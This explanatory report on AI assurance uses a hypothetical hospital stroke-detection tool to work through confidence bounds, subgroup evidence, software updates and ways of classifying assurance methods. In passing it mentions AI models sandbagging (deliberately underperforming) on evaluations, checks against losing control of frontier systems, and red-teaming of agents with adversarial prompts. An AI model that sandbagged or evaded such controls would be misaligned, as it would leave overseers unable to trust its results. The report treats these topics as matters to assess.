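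"AI assurance" has no settled Chinese translation. Zhao provisionally uses *AI baozhang* and notes that China's 2022 standard on AI terminology offers no widely accepted equivalent. Zhao explains the term as a set of activities, such as testing, auditing and certifying, but ISO/IEC/IEEE defines assurance as grounds for confidence, so using *AI baozhang* to translate that definition would change its meaning. In everyday Chinese, *baozhang* also suggests a safeguard or guarantee, which could again imply a promise of success. The French title of ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary keeps the word *assurance*, which in French also means insurance.

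A definition made of slots works fairly well across languages. In Chinese, "the tool is *anquan*" could mean that it is safe and won't harm patients, or that it is secure and nobody can tamper with it. An entry such as "the tool flags at least 90% of strokes" avoids this ambiguity because it uses neither "safe" nor "secure". A translator who isn't sure how to render "assurance" can still translate all nine entries.

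### One hospital and 200 strokes

Suppose the laboratory runs the test and the tool flags 188 of the 200 strokes, or 94%. This is above the claimed minimum of 90%, but another 200 strokes would probably give a slightly different figure. The laboratory therefore calculates how low the tool's long-run rate could plausibly be.

It uses a method that the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927. For any long-run rate *p*, the results of repeated tests on *n* strokes would vary with a standard deviation of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Wilson's interval contains every *p* for which the observed rate *p̂* lies within *z* of these standard deviations. Solving for the smallest such *p* gives the lower bound:

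(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is 0.94 and *n* is 200. The value of *z* depends on whether the laboratory uses a two-sided interval or a one-sided lower bound. At 95% confidence, a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while a one-sided lower bound allows the whole 5% at the lower end.

| Rule | *z* | *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* | Term subtracted | Divisor | Lower bound |
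|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% | 1.960 | 0.9496 | 0.0343 | 1.0192 | 89.8% |
| One-sided 95% | 1.645 | 0.9468 | 0.0284 | 1.0135 | 90.6% |

On the same evidence, the tool fails under the two-sided rule and passes under the one-sided rule, although both rules are respectable and both are called "95% confidence". If the tool's long-run rate were exactly 90%, it would find 188 or more strokes in about 3.2% of such tests. That is above the two-sided rule's limit of 2.5% but below the one-sided rule's limit of 5%.

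The one-sided rule fits the claim better, because it is fine for the tool to find more strokes than promised. But a hospital might want the two-sided rule because it is stricter. With 200 strokes, a tool whose true rate is only 90% would pass the one-sided rule about 5.7% of the time and the two-sided rule about 1.7% of the time. The stricter rule also rejects more good tools. A tool with a true rate of 95% would pass the one-sided rule 87% of the time and the two-sided rule only 70% of the time. ISO/IEC/IEEE derive the permissible uncertainty from the purpose of the claim, so the hospital should weigh the harm of a missed stroke against the loss from rejecting a good tool.

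The rule must be fixed before the test, because a vendor that can choose afterwards will always find one that its tool passes. The choice includes the interval formula as well as whether the rule is one-sided or two-sided. The formula in many textbooks, the Wald interval, subtracts 1.96 standard errors from 94%. This gives a two-sided lower end of 90.7%, so the tool would pass even the stricter rule. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the Wald interval often contains the true rate less frequently than it should, and that the textbook advice on when it is safe is misleading. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. The Agresti–Coull lower ends here are 89.7% (two-sided) and 90.5% (one-sided), so the verdicts match Wilson's.

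*Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) points out that one-sided bounds can be even harder to construct well than two-sided intervals, because the distribution of results is lopsided. If the tool had found 187 strokes, Wilson's one-sided bound would have been 90.01% and the so-called exact method would have given just under 90%. The contract should therefore name the formula as well as the confidence level. The rest of this example assumes that the hospital and the vendor agreed on Wilson's one-sided bound, so the tool passes.

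### Patients over 80

The laboratory then divides the results by age. The tool found 45 of the 50 strokes in patients over 80 and 143 of the 150 in everyone else.

| Patients | Strokes found | Rate | One-sided lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 45 of 50 | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| 80 or under | 143 of 150 | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| All | 188 of 200 | 94.0% | 90.6% |

The claim about all patients still stands, but the evidence does not support the same claim about patients over 80. With only 50 strokes in that group, the tool would have had to find 49 to pass. This doesn't show that the tool is worse for older patients, because if age made no difference, five or more of the 12 misses would still fall in this group about 15% of the time. The hospital knows less about these patients, who may be the ones it worries about most.

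Whether this counts against the tool depends on what the hospital had claimed. *Fair by design* (2024) describes how to build an assurance case for the fairness of clinical decision software. It starts with the claim that the software is fair and breaks this into narrower claims, such as that the software does not discriminate against marginalised groups of patients. Here the narrower claim might be that the tool finds at least 90% of strokes in patients over 80. If the hospital had written that down at the start, it would have known that it needed more than 50 strokes from that age group. It should also name the groups in advance, because anyone who checks 20 groups afterwards will probably find one that looks bad.

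### The scanner's new software

A month after the tool goes into use, the scanner's manufacturer installs new software that sharpens the images. Nobody has touched the stroke tool.

Richard and colleagues explain that test evidence comes from a particular system under particular conditions, with particular sampled points and measures. It supports a claim about the system in use only as far as all of these match how it is used. At the hospital, the tool and the measure are the same as before, but the conditions have changed. Sharper images might make the tool perform better or worse, and we can't tell which from the 188 strokes.

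If the hospital has kept the scanner's raw data, it can reconstruct the same 200 scans with the new software and run the tool on them. Suppose the tool now misses three strokes that it found before and finds one that it had missed. It now finds 186 of the 200, or 93%, and the lower bound falls to 89.4%. This is weak evidence that the update did harm, since four changed answers could easily split three to one by chance. But the results no longer support the claim as strongly as the contract requires. Without the raw data, the hospital would have to wait about five months for another 200 strokes.

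### Does the tool have assurance?

The published definitions give different answers as the story goes on.

| Event | List of properties | Process | Grounds for confidence | Independent opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of 89.8% under the two-sided rule | Undecided | Yes, but the work isn't finished | No | Yes, with an unfavourable opinion |
| Bound of 90.6% under the one-sided rule | Undecided | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a favourable opinion |
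| 45 of 50 strokes found in patients over 80 | Undecided, but fairness is in question | Yes, if the team treats the misses as a risk | Not for a claim about these patients | Only if the criteria mention age |
| New scanner software | Undecided | Yes, if the team restarts the process | No, until someone shows that the result still applies | Only for the old software |

Under the list of properties, the test establishes very little. It gives evidence about whether the outcomes are valid, and perhaps whether they are fair, but not about whether patients understand the tool, and none of the eight properties has a threshold. Still, only this one of the four definitions would lead someone to ask about older patients if nobody had thought of them.

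The process definition is most useful when the scanner changes. The plan that Robbins and colleagues require can list changes in the system's operating environment as reasons to repeat the process, so it can cover the scanner even though the vendor never altered the tool. The definition is least useful for the numbers, because a careful team might obtain either 89.8% or 90.6%.

Under the definition based on grounds, the result depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim includes the scanner's old software as a condition, the evidence still supports it after the update, but that condition no longer holds at the hospital. If the claim doesn't mention the scanner, it also covers the new images, and someone has to explain why the old results are relevant to them.

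An independent opinion can be assurance even when it is unfavourable, because the assessor's job is to reach a conclusion whether or not the tool passes. Readers also need to know what the conclusion covers. For example, in an attestation engagement under ISAE 3000, an accountant could confirm that the vendor correctly reported 188 out of 200 without giving an opinion on whether the tool meets the 90% limit.

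The working definition gives the same answers as the one based on grounds until the scanner changes. The working definition's expiry slot then ends the assurance on the day of the update, even if nobody has noticed a problem. This is safe but expensive, because the hospital has to renew the assurance even after updates that only fix the date display. The hospital could reduce the cost by limiting the rule to updates that affect images, but it would then depend on the manufacturer to describe its updates honestly.

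### Common faults and how to spot them

A reader can use the same slots to check other people's documents. Four faults leave visible signs that a buyer can look for without understanding the technology.

A claim without a context is usually a percentage, such as "94% accurate", with no patients, place or comparison specified. This could mean that the tool finds 94% of strokes, or that it classifies 94% of scans correctly. If 5 scans in 100 show a stroke, a tool that never flagged a stroke would classify 95% of scans correctly. The buyer should ask what the vendor counted and where.

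Another mistake is to treat a company's certificate as if it certified the company's product. A company certificate's statement of scope names an organisation, an office or a "management system" but no product and version. A vendor may state this scope openly on the certificate but much less clearly in its brochure. Kim and colleagues cite a distinction between process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system can do. They report that researchers on the two seldom engage with each other.

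An assurance level lacks criteria when it is only a grade or an adjective ("level 3", "high assurance") and no document states what a system must do to reach it or what would make the system lose it. Large AI companies' safety plans have this fault too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' published plans and found that assurance processes, here meaning measures against losing control of a system, were the weakest part of how they proposed to treat risk. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%. It described what the measures should achieve, for example that a model should not be able to carry out tasks autonomously, but these descriptions were closer to goals than to measurable thresholds. None of the 12 gave evidence that its assurance processes met its thresholds. The scores are the reviewers' judgements, and companies may have revised their plans since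 December 2025. A reader can check any new plan for the same fault by looking for the number or event that would count as failure.

The missing end date is the easiest fault to see. The document has a date of issue but no expiry date, no version number and no list of changes that would require a new test. A vendor can sometimes justify leaving out an end date by monitoring the tool continuously. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to adjust the confidence in a safety argument while the system is running, so that it can fall as soon as the evidence gets worse. But a vendor that works this way should be able to show the hospital the current confidence figure and the figure at which the hospital should stop relying on the tool.

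## Using a working definition to sort assurance methods

Once the hospital has written its claim about the stroke tool, it has to choose methods that can support that claim. Assessors and vendors offer many, including audits, benchmark scores, proofs and certificates. Shaw complains that software engineering lacks consistent, comparable descriptions of its assurance techniques, which makes it hard to choose between them in a principled way. Several groups have tried to classify assurance methods, and their classifications differ mainly in the criteria they use.

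### More than 200 papers, scored out of ten

Batarseh and colleagues proposed their eight-property definition in a survey of assurance research, so the survey is a natural test of whether a definition helps to sort methods. They searched for work on assurance, validation, verification and testing in nine branches of AI, from expert systems to deep learning, and added topics such as data bias and explainable AI. The search covered 1985 to 2021 and included books, dissertations and industry white papers. They found more than 200 papers that described methods.

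They then scored each paper on ten yes-or-no metrics, worth one point each. Three points depend on scope: whether the method is specific to AI, works for several kinds of AI system, and can handle a large one. Four more are for a formal description of the method, a large dataset, a real-world application and a comparison with other methods. The last three are for reporting successful results, stating that the method produced an assured system, and having no obvious limitations. Only two papers scored 10, a 2019 paper by Tao and colleagues on AI in general and a 2020 paper by D'Alterio and colleagues on explainable AI.

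This scale favors confident authors because two of its ten points reward declared success. In the survey's appendix, about nine papers in ten earn both of these points or neither, so the second adds little information. The metric labeled "mentioned limitations" gives its point to methods without obvious limitations, so a team that openly discusses its method's weaknesses could score lower than a team that hides them.

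Kurd and Kelly's 2003 paper on neural networks for safety-critical use scores 1, for generality. A 2020 framework for internal audits by Raji and colleagues, which the survey attributes to a team at Google, scores 3. It gets no points for datasets or successful results, but an audit procedure probably has no success rate to report. A paper comparing one liver-imaging algorithm with manual work and a paper on the design of one cruise-control system each score 9. Both have "validation" in their titles, but they mainly report on those systems and do not offer a method for checking others. Frameworks don't always score low, since a 2020 EASA report also scores 9.

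Batarseh and colleagues meant the scores to measure how useful a paper is as a reference, and a dataset or a comparison does make a paper more useful to researchers. But the scores don't measure whether a method gives correct answers, which claim its results could support, or who could use it and with what access. None of the ten metrics concerns any of the eight properties in the survey's definition of assurance, so the survey doesn't sort methods by its own definition.

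The survey's proposed roadmap, which has axes for AI branch, domain of use and goal, would be more useful to the hospital than a total score. But of these three, the survey's main table has a column only for the branch. Batarseh and colleagues left out the domain because many papers did not report it or reported it inconsistently. The branch column can also mislead, since it classes both the audit framework by Raji and colleagues and a European Commission policy paper as explainable AI.

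The branches also go out of date quickly. Only three papers in the table are listed under natural language processing, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024.

Batarseh and colleagues also drew trend lines for 11 categories of research and expected assurance work to keep growing. None of the lines has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real trend. The p-values range from 0.15 for reinforcement learning to 0.97 for expert systems. If there were no real trends and the lines were independent, the smallest p-value would be 0.15 or less about 83% of the time. Interest may still have grown, since more than half of the papers in the appendix date from 2018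 or later, but dividing them among 11 categories probably leaves too few in each to establish a trend.

### MITRE's 66 needs

Ward and colleagues at MITRE sorted needs instead of papers. They collected about 50 documents that contained a scheme for AI assurance and picked the ten most comprehensive. They listed the concepts in two of these, NIST's risk management framework and a 2020 review of AI principles by Fjeld and colleagues, and then added concepts from the other eight.

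Documents often used different names for the same concept, and Ward and colleagues merged these under one name and definition. They also separated concepts that a document had joined. For example, Fjeld and colleagues pair safety with security, while NIST pairs security with resilience, so neither category fits inside the other. Some frameworks defined two terms by reference to each other. The MITRE team then grouped the concepts by theme, asked experts and users to comment, and compared the result with randomly chosen documents from the rest of the collection until they had nothing more to change.

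The finished map has 11 categories, such as "effective", "safe", "private" and "equitable", which contain 66 specific needs, or about 49 without repeats. "Transparent" appears under seven categories because people need different information for different purposes. It always means that people can make the system's functions, operations and outcomes explicit, and a qualifier states what this requires in each category. Under "private", people should know what personal information the system processes. Under "equitable", someone must clearly communicate any differences in how the system treats individuals and groups. Under "governable", outsiders need enough information to assess the system's oversight.

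A vendor could meet one of these needs and fail the others. The stroke tool's vendor might tell patients what happens to their scans but never publish the tool's miss rate for women. The qualifiers therefore bring "transparent" closer to a claim that someone could check. But MITRE made the map to help teams discover risks, so it doesn't set thresholds or match needs to methods. It defines "accurate" as closeness to the true values, and the hospital still has to decide how close the tool's results must be and how to test them.

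### Six techniques from the British government

The UK government's 2024 guide starts from the techniques. It describes six and gives an invented example of each.

| Technique | Purpose | Example in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | To identify what could go wrong when a company develops or uses a system | An education company asks staff about the risks of using AI to personalise videos |
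| Impact assessment | To anticipate wider effects, for instance on the environment or human rights | A waste company considers a new sorting system |
| Bias audit | To find unfair bias in a system's inputs or outputs | An auditor finds that a recruitment tool favours applicants from a certain area |
| Compliance audit | To check adherence to policies, regulations and laws | A manufacturer prepares to sell a product abroad |
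| Conformity assessment | To demonstrate that a product or system meets requirements | An accredited body certifies a technology company's products |
| Formal verification | To establish whether a system satisfies specific requirements, often by mathematical proof | A bank checks an updated model for mortgage applications |

The guide calls this a sample, and it has no entry for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or for monitoring after release. The entries also overlap, because a conformity assessment can include testing, verification and certification. The guide recommends qualitative methods where uncertainty or subjectivity is high, and quantitative ones where objective measurement is possible.

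The mortgage example overstates what formal verification can do. A proof covers only the requirements that someone has stated, but according to the guide, formal verification ensures that the bank identifies any potential risks or errors before it uses the model. If no stated requirement concerns applicants from poor neighbourhoods, the model could pass verification and still discriminate against those applicants.

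A smaller table in the guide is more promising because it starts with what an organisation wants to demonstrate, then lists a technique, a provider and the criteria. For example, a company that wants to show good internal governance could have an accredited body assess it against ISO/IEC 42001. The table has only three entries, and none covers how well a system performs.

### Starting from the claim

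The slots of the working definition suggest a similar order. The hospital can start with a claim and ask which methods bear on it, what evidence they produce, at what stage they can be used, and who can run them, with what access. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) instead starts with regulations and works through six linked groups of concepts to evidence from a system in operation, which should suit a company that has to prove compliance.

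Shaw proposes a "field guide" to assurance techniques with similar entries, plus the skill and cost each technique requires and how well it scales. Nobody has compiled it yet. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording the relevance, coverage and strength (formal, empirical or procedural) of the evidence for each claim. It advises against combining them into a single score, because proofs and tests provide different kinds of confidence. The same objection applies to scoring methods out of ten. The hospital couldn't tell from a total of 7 whether a method is weak in general or merely unsuitable for its claim.

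A method's name can be a poor guide to the claim it supports. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two benchmarks measuring the same thing should rank the models in much the same order. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. Among the rest, tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed, but tests of the same safety concept often did not. Correlations between tests of bias, or between tests of refusal, were frequently close to zero or negative.

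In one question from BBQ, one of these bias tests, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

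Sound safety tests can agree only weakly with each other, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately. But a buyer who sees only a test's label can't tell which part it measured. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and just over half came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to. These figures depend on the judgement of 29 reviewers, who agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper.

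Formal verification has a different weakness, which is that its claims are precise but narrow. A typical claim is that no change to an input within stated limits will alter the model's output. Researchers compare tools for checking such claims in an annual competition, described most recently in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers run every tool on standard hardware and compare how fast the tools are and how well they handle larger problems. Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

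The tools require extensive access to the model and a lot of computing power. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that an early and influential approach needs the model's full architecture and weights, and becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Christensen and colleagues add that the computation required by one such tool, Reluplex, grows exponentially with the size of the network.

A hospital may still have a statistical question after a successful proof. Suppose an assessor takes 200 scans that the stroke tool flagged correctly, and proves for 180 of them that no change in brightness within a set limit would remove the flag. The proofs cover only those 180 scans, so to estimate how many of next year's correctly flagged scans will have the same protection, the assessor has to treat the 200 as a sample. By Wilson's one-sided formula, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence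 that at least 86% of correctly flagged scans have this protection, provided that next year's scans resemble this year's.

Some methods examine a running system or other people's evidence. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses an aviation model's uncertainty as a check during operation. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers reviewing assurance cases, which people still do mostly by hand. It turns review criteria into formal rules and puts them in prompts for a language model, but still recommends keeping a person involved.

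The table below sorts 13 methods by the claims they could support for the stroke tool. The examples come from several fields. Some are older, and some are proposals that nobody has carried out yet.

| Method | Claim it could support | Evidence it yields | Stage | Who can run it, and with what access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk or impact assessment | The hospital has considered harm to patients whose scans move down the queue | A list of possible harms and responses | Before purchase, and after a change of use | The hospital or an assessor who can interview staff and patients | Kim and colleagues' interviews about a housing tool (2026) |
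| Data checks | The test scans include patients over 80 on both scanners | Counts for each combination, and a list of gaps | Before training and before testing | Anyone who has the data and its labels | Lanus and colleagues' pilot study of skewed data (2025) |
| Benchmark test | The tool flags 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans | A score with an interval | Before release and after updates | Anyone who can run the tool on the set | The language-model tests that Desai and colleagues compared (2026) |
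| Red teaming | Someone who can alter a scan cannot easily hide a stroke from the tool | Successful attacks, and a record of failed attempts | Before release and after updates | Skilled attackers who can run the system | AIUC's adversarial prompts for AI agents (2026) |
| Bias audit | Miss rates for women and men differ by no more than 5 points | Error rates for each group | Before release and during use | An assessor with results, diagnoses and patient details | The recruitment audit in the UK government's guide (2024, invented) |
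| Formal verification | No change in brightness within a set limit removes the flag from these scans | A proof or a counterexample | After training | A specialist with the model's architecture and weights | The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe (2026) |
| Interpretability | The tool responds to the blocked artery and not to a mark from the scanner | Measurements of the model's internals, or highlighted areas | After training and after unexplained errors | Usually the developer, or an assessor with access to the internals | Checks for sandbagging proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) |
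| Trial with users | Doctors open 85% of flags within an hour | Records of what people did | Before full use | The hospital, without access to the model's internals | MITRE's hospital robot (2024) |
| Run-time monitoring | The tool warns doctors about scans unlike those in its tests | A log of warnings | During use | The operator, with a monitor built into the system | The landing system (2025) |
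| Incident monitoring | The hospital and vendor investigate every reported miss | Reports of failures and their causes | During use | The hospital and the vendor together | The 72-hour reporting rule in Illinois (2026) |
| Compliance audit | The vendor followed its own testing policy | Records and interviews | At set intervals | An auditor with access to documents and staff | The audits required in Illinois from 2028 |
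| Management-system certification | The vendor has a working procedure for retesting after updates | A certificate and the audit behind it | At set intervals | A certification body with access to the company's records | The British accreditation pilot for ISO/IEC 42001 (2025) |
| Assurance-case review | The evidence supports the claim about missed strokes | A list of gaps and unanswered doubts | Before acceptance and after major changes | A reviewer with the whole case | The tests of language models in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) |

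The access column matters most to a buyer. The hospital can run a trial or compare error rates on its own, but it can't attempt a proof unless the vendor hands over the model. An outside assessor often has more access than the hospital but less than the vendor. Kim and colleagues want assessors to collect even the code used to analyse the test results. They also use a chart of who is responsible for what, so that assessors know whom to question about each stage. Ideally, they want an assessment after every stage.

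### Moving a method to another field

A method that works in one field may need a good deal of new work in another. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), for example, deals with changes in how a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, appears from a different viewpoint. The researchers could use a network from the verification competition for road signs, but the competition had no benchmark for runway visibility, so they had to train a network themselves.

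They also changed the runway task to suit the method. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels because current verification tools couldn't process larger ones. They relabelled the dataset, which was originally for locating runways, for the simpler task of detecting whether a runway is visible. They left out images in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels to make the two classes easier to separate.

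The mathematics transferred, but the network, images and labels did not. The claim also became narrower because it left out runways that cover only a few pixels. Those runways are probably far away or partly out of view, and a pilot might care a great deal about them. If someone applied the method to the stroke tool and shrank the scans to 32 by 32 pixels, a small clot might no longer be visible, and a proof about those images would be of little use to the hospital.

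Assurance cases move between fields more easily because their structure doesn't depend on the subject. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies them to a digital twin, a computer model of air traffic over the UK. It divides a goal claim into narrower property claims, much as *Fair by design* does for clinical software, so a reviewer could check both for unsupported claims in the same way.

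But the contents have to be new. Evidence about the digital twin might come from comparing simulated flights with recorded ones, whereas evidence about clinical software has to come from patients. The reviewers also need different knowledge. An air traffic controller might notice at once that a simulated aircraft climbs too fast, but not know whether a hospital has labelled its stroke cases correctly.

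A bias audit mostly involves comparing numbers for different groups, and an auditor who moves it to a new setting can choose the wrong numbers. An auditor of a recruitment tool may compare how often the tool passes applicants from each group. The company never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so it's hard to count wrongful rejections. In the hospital, a radiologist reads every scan, so an auditor can count the strokes that the tool missed.

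Suppose the auditor keeps the recruitment measure anyway. In every age group, the tool flags 93% of strokes and 30% of other scans. If 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones have had a stroke, it flags about 36% of older patients and 31% of younger ones. The recruitment measure shows a gap of five percentage points, although the tool misses 7% of strokes in both groups. If the vendor closed the gap by flagging fewer older patients, the tool would probably miss more of their strokes. The auditor can still compare groups, but has to decide again which error matters, who suffers from it and how large a difference is acceptable.

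### Claims without methods, and methods without claims

Gaps in support are easier to see when assurance methods are listed next to specific claims than when they are listed next to general properties. A vendor can write "bias audit" next to "fair" and "certified management system" next to "trustworthy", and the list will look complete.

For example, the hospital may want to claim that stroke patients get treatment sooner because of the tool. Benchmark tests, bias audits and proofs assess the tool's flags, but a patient can wait for hours after a correct flag. A trial with users could measure how long patients wait for treatment. It would also need a comparison with a ward or a period without the tool, because an average wait of 70 minutes with the tool could be shorter or longer than the wait without it.

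No method can directly assess a claim about next year's version of the tool either, so the hospital should treat it as unsupported until it can test that version. Other claims are too broad, such as the need on MITRE's map that a system "works in humanity's best interests". None of the 13 methods could yield evidence for or against this until someone broke it down into narrower claims.

Another gap is that an impact assessment predicts a system's effects before anyone uses it, but none of the methods in the table routinely checks whether those predictions came true. For example, the waste company in the British guide might expect its sorting system to reduce landfill, but it would have to weigh the rubbish a year later to find out.

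The end of a system's life is also easy to forget. *Privacy Foundations* treats it as a stage of assurance, in which an organisation keeps the minimum evidence that later checks might need and deletes records that could reveal private information. When the hospital stops using the stroke tool, it may want the vendor to delete patients' scans but still want to be able to investigate a stroke that the tool missed. A compliance audit could check this only if the contract required it.

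Other activities produce results that don't relate to any stated claim. About a quarter of the papers in the survey by Batarseh and colleagues fall under explainable AI. A tool that highlights part of a brain scan can be useful, but its output isn't evidence for anything until someone makes a claim, such as that the highlighted area contains the blockage. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described a need for "constant validation" at a company that was not yet doing it systematically. Without a claim, the company can't determine what to validate or which results would be bad enough to act on.

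Another interviewee, in financial analytics, used several models to check one another's work. As with the car that misses a pedestrian in several video frames, the extra checks help only if the mistakes are independent. Two stroke tools trained on the same archive may miss nearly the same strokes. The hospital would need evidence about how often the tools fail on the same cases, which agreement between them doesn't provide.

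Shaw suggests a simple record that would make these gaps visible. Each entry has an attribute, a value, the value's credibility, and the value's source, which may be a requirement, a measurement or someone's judgement. For the stroke tool, part of the record might look like this.

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | No more than 10% | 95% confidence needed | Requirement in the contract |
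| Miss rate | 7% | Low | Vendor's test on 100 archived strokes |
| Miss rate | 6% | High | Laboratory's test on 200 strokes from this hospital |
| Time to treatment | At least 10 minutes shorter than before | 95% confidence needed | Requirement in the contract |
| Highlighted area contains the blockage | 80% of flagged strokes | Medium | Vendor's test |

The time to treatment has a requirement but no measurement, so the hospital has to find a way to measure it or drop the claim. There is no requirement for the highlighting, which was measured at 80%. If doctors will use the highlighted areas to find blockages, the hospital should decide how often those areas must be right. If doctors will ignore them, the 80% doesn't belong in the assurance case.
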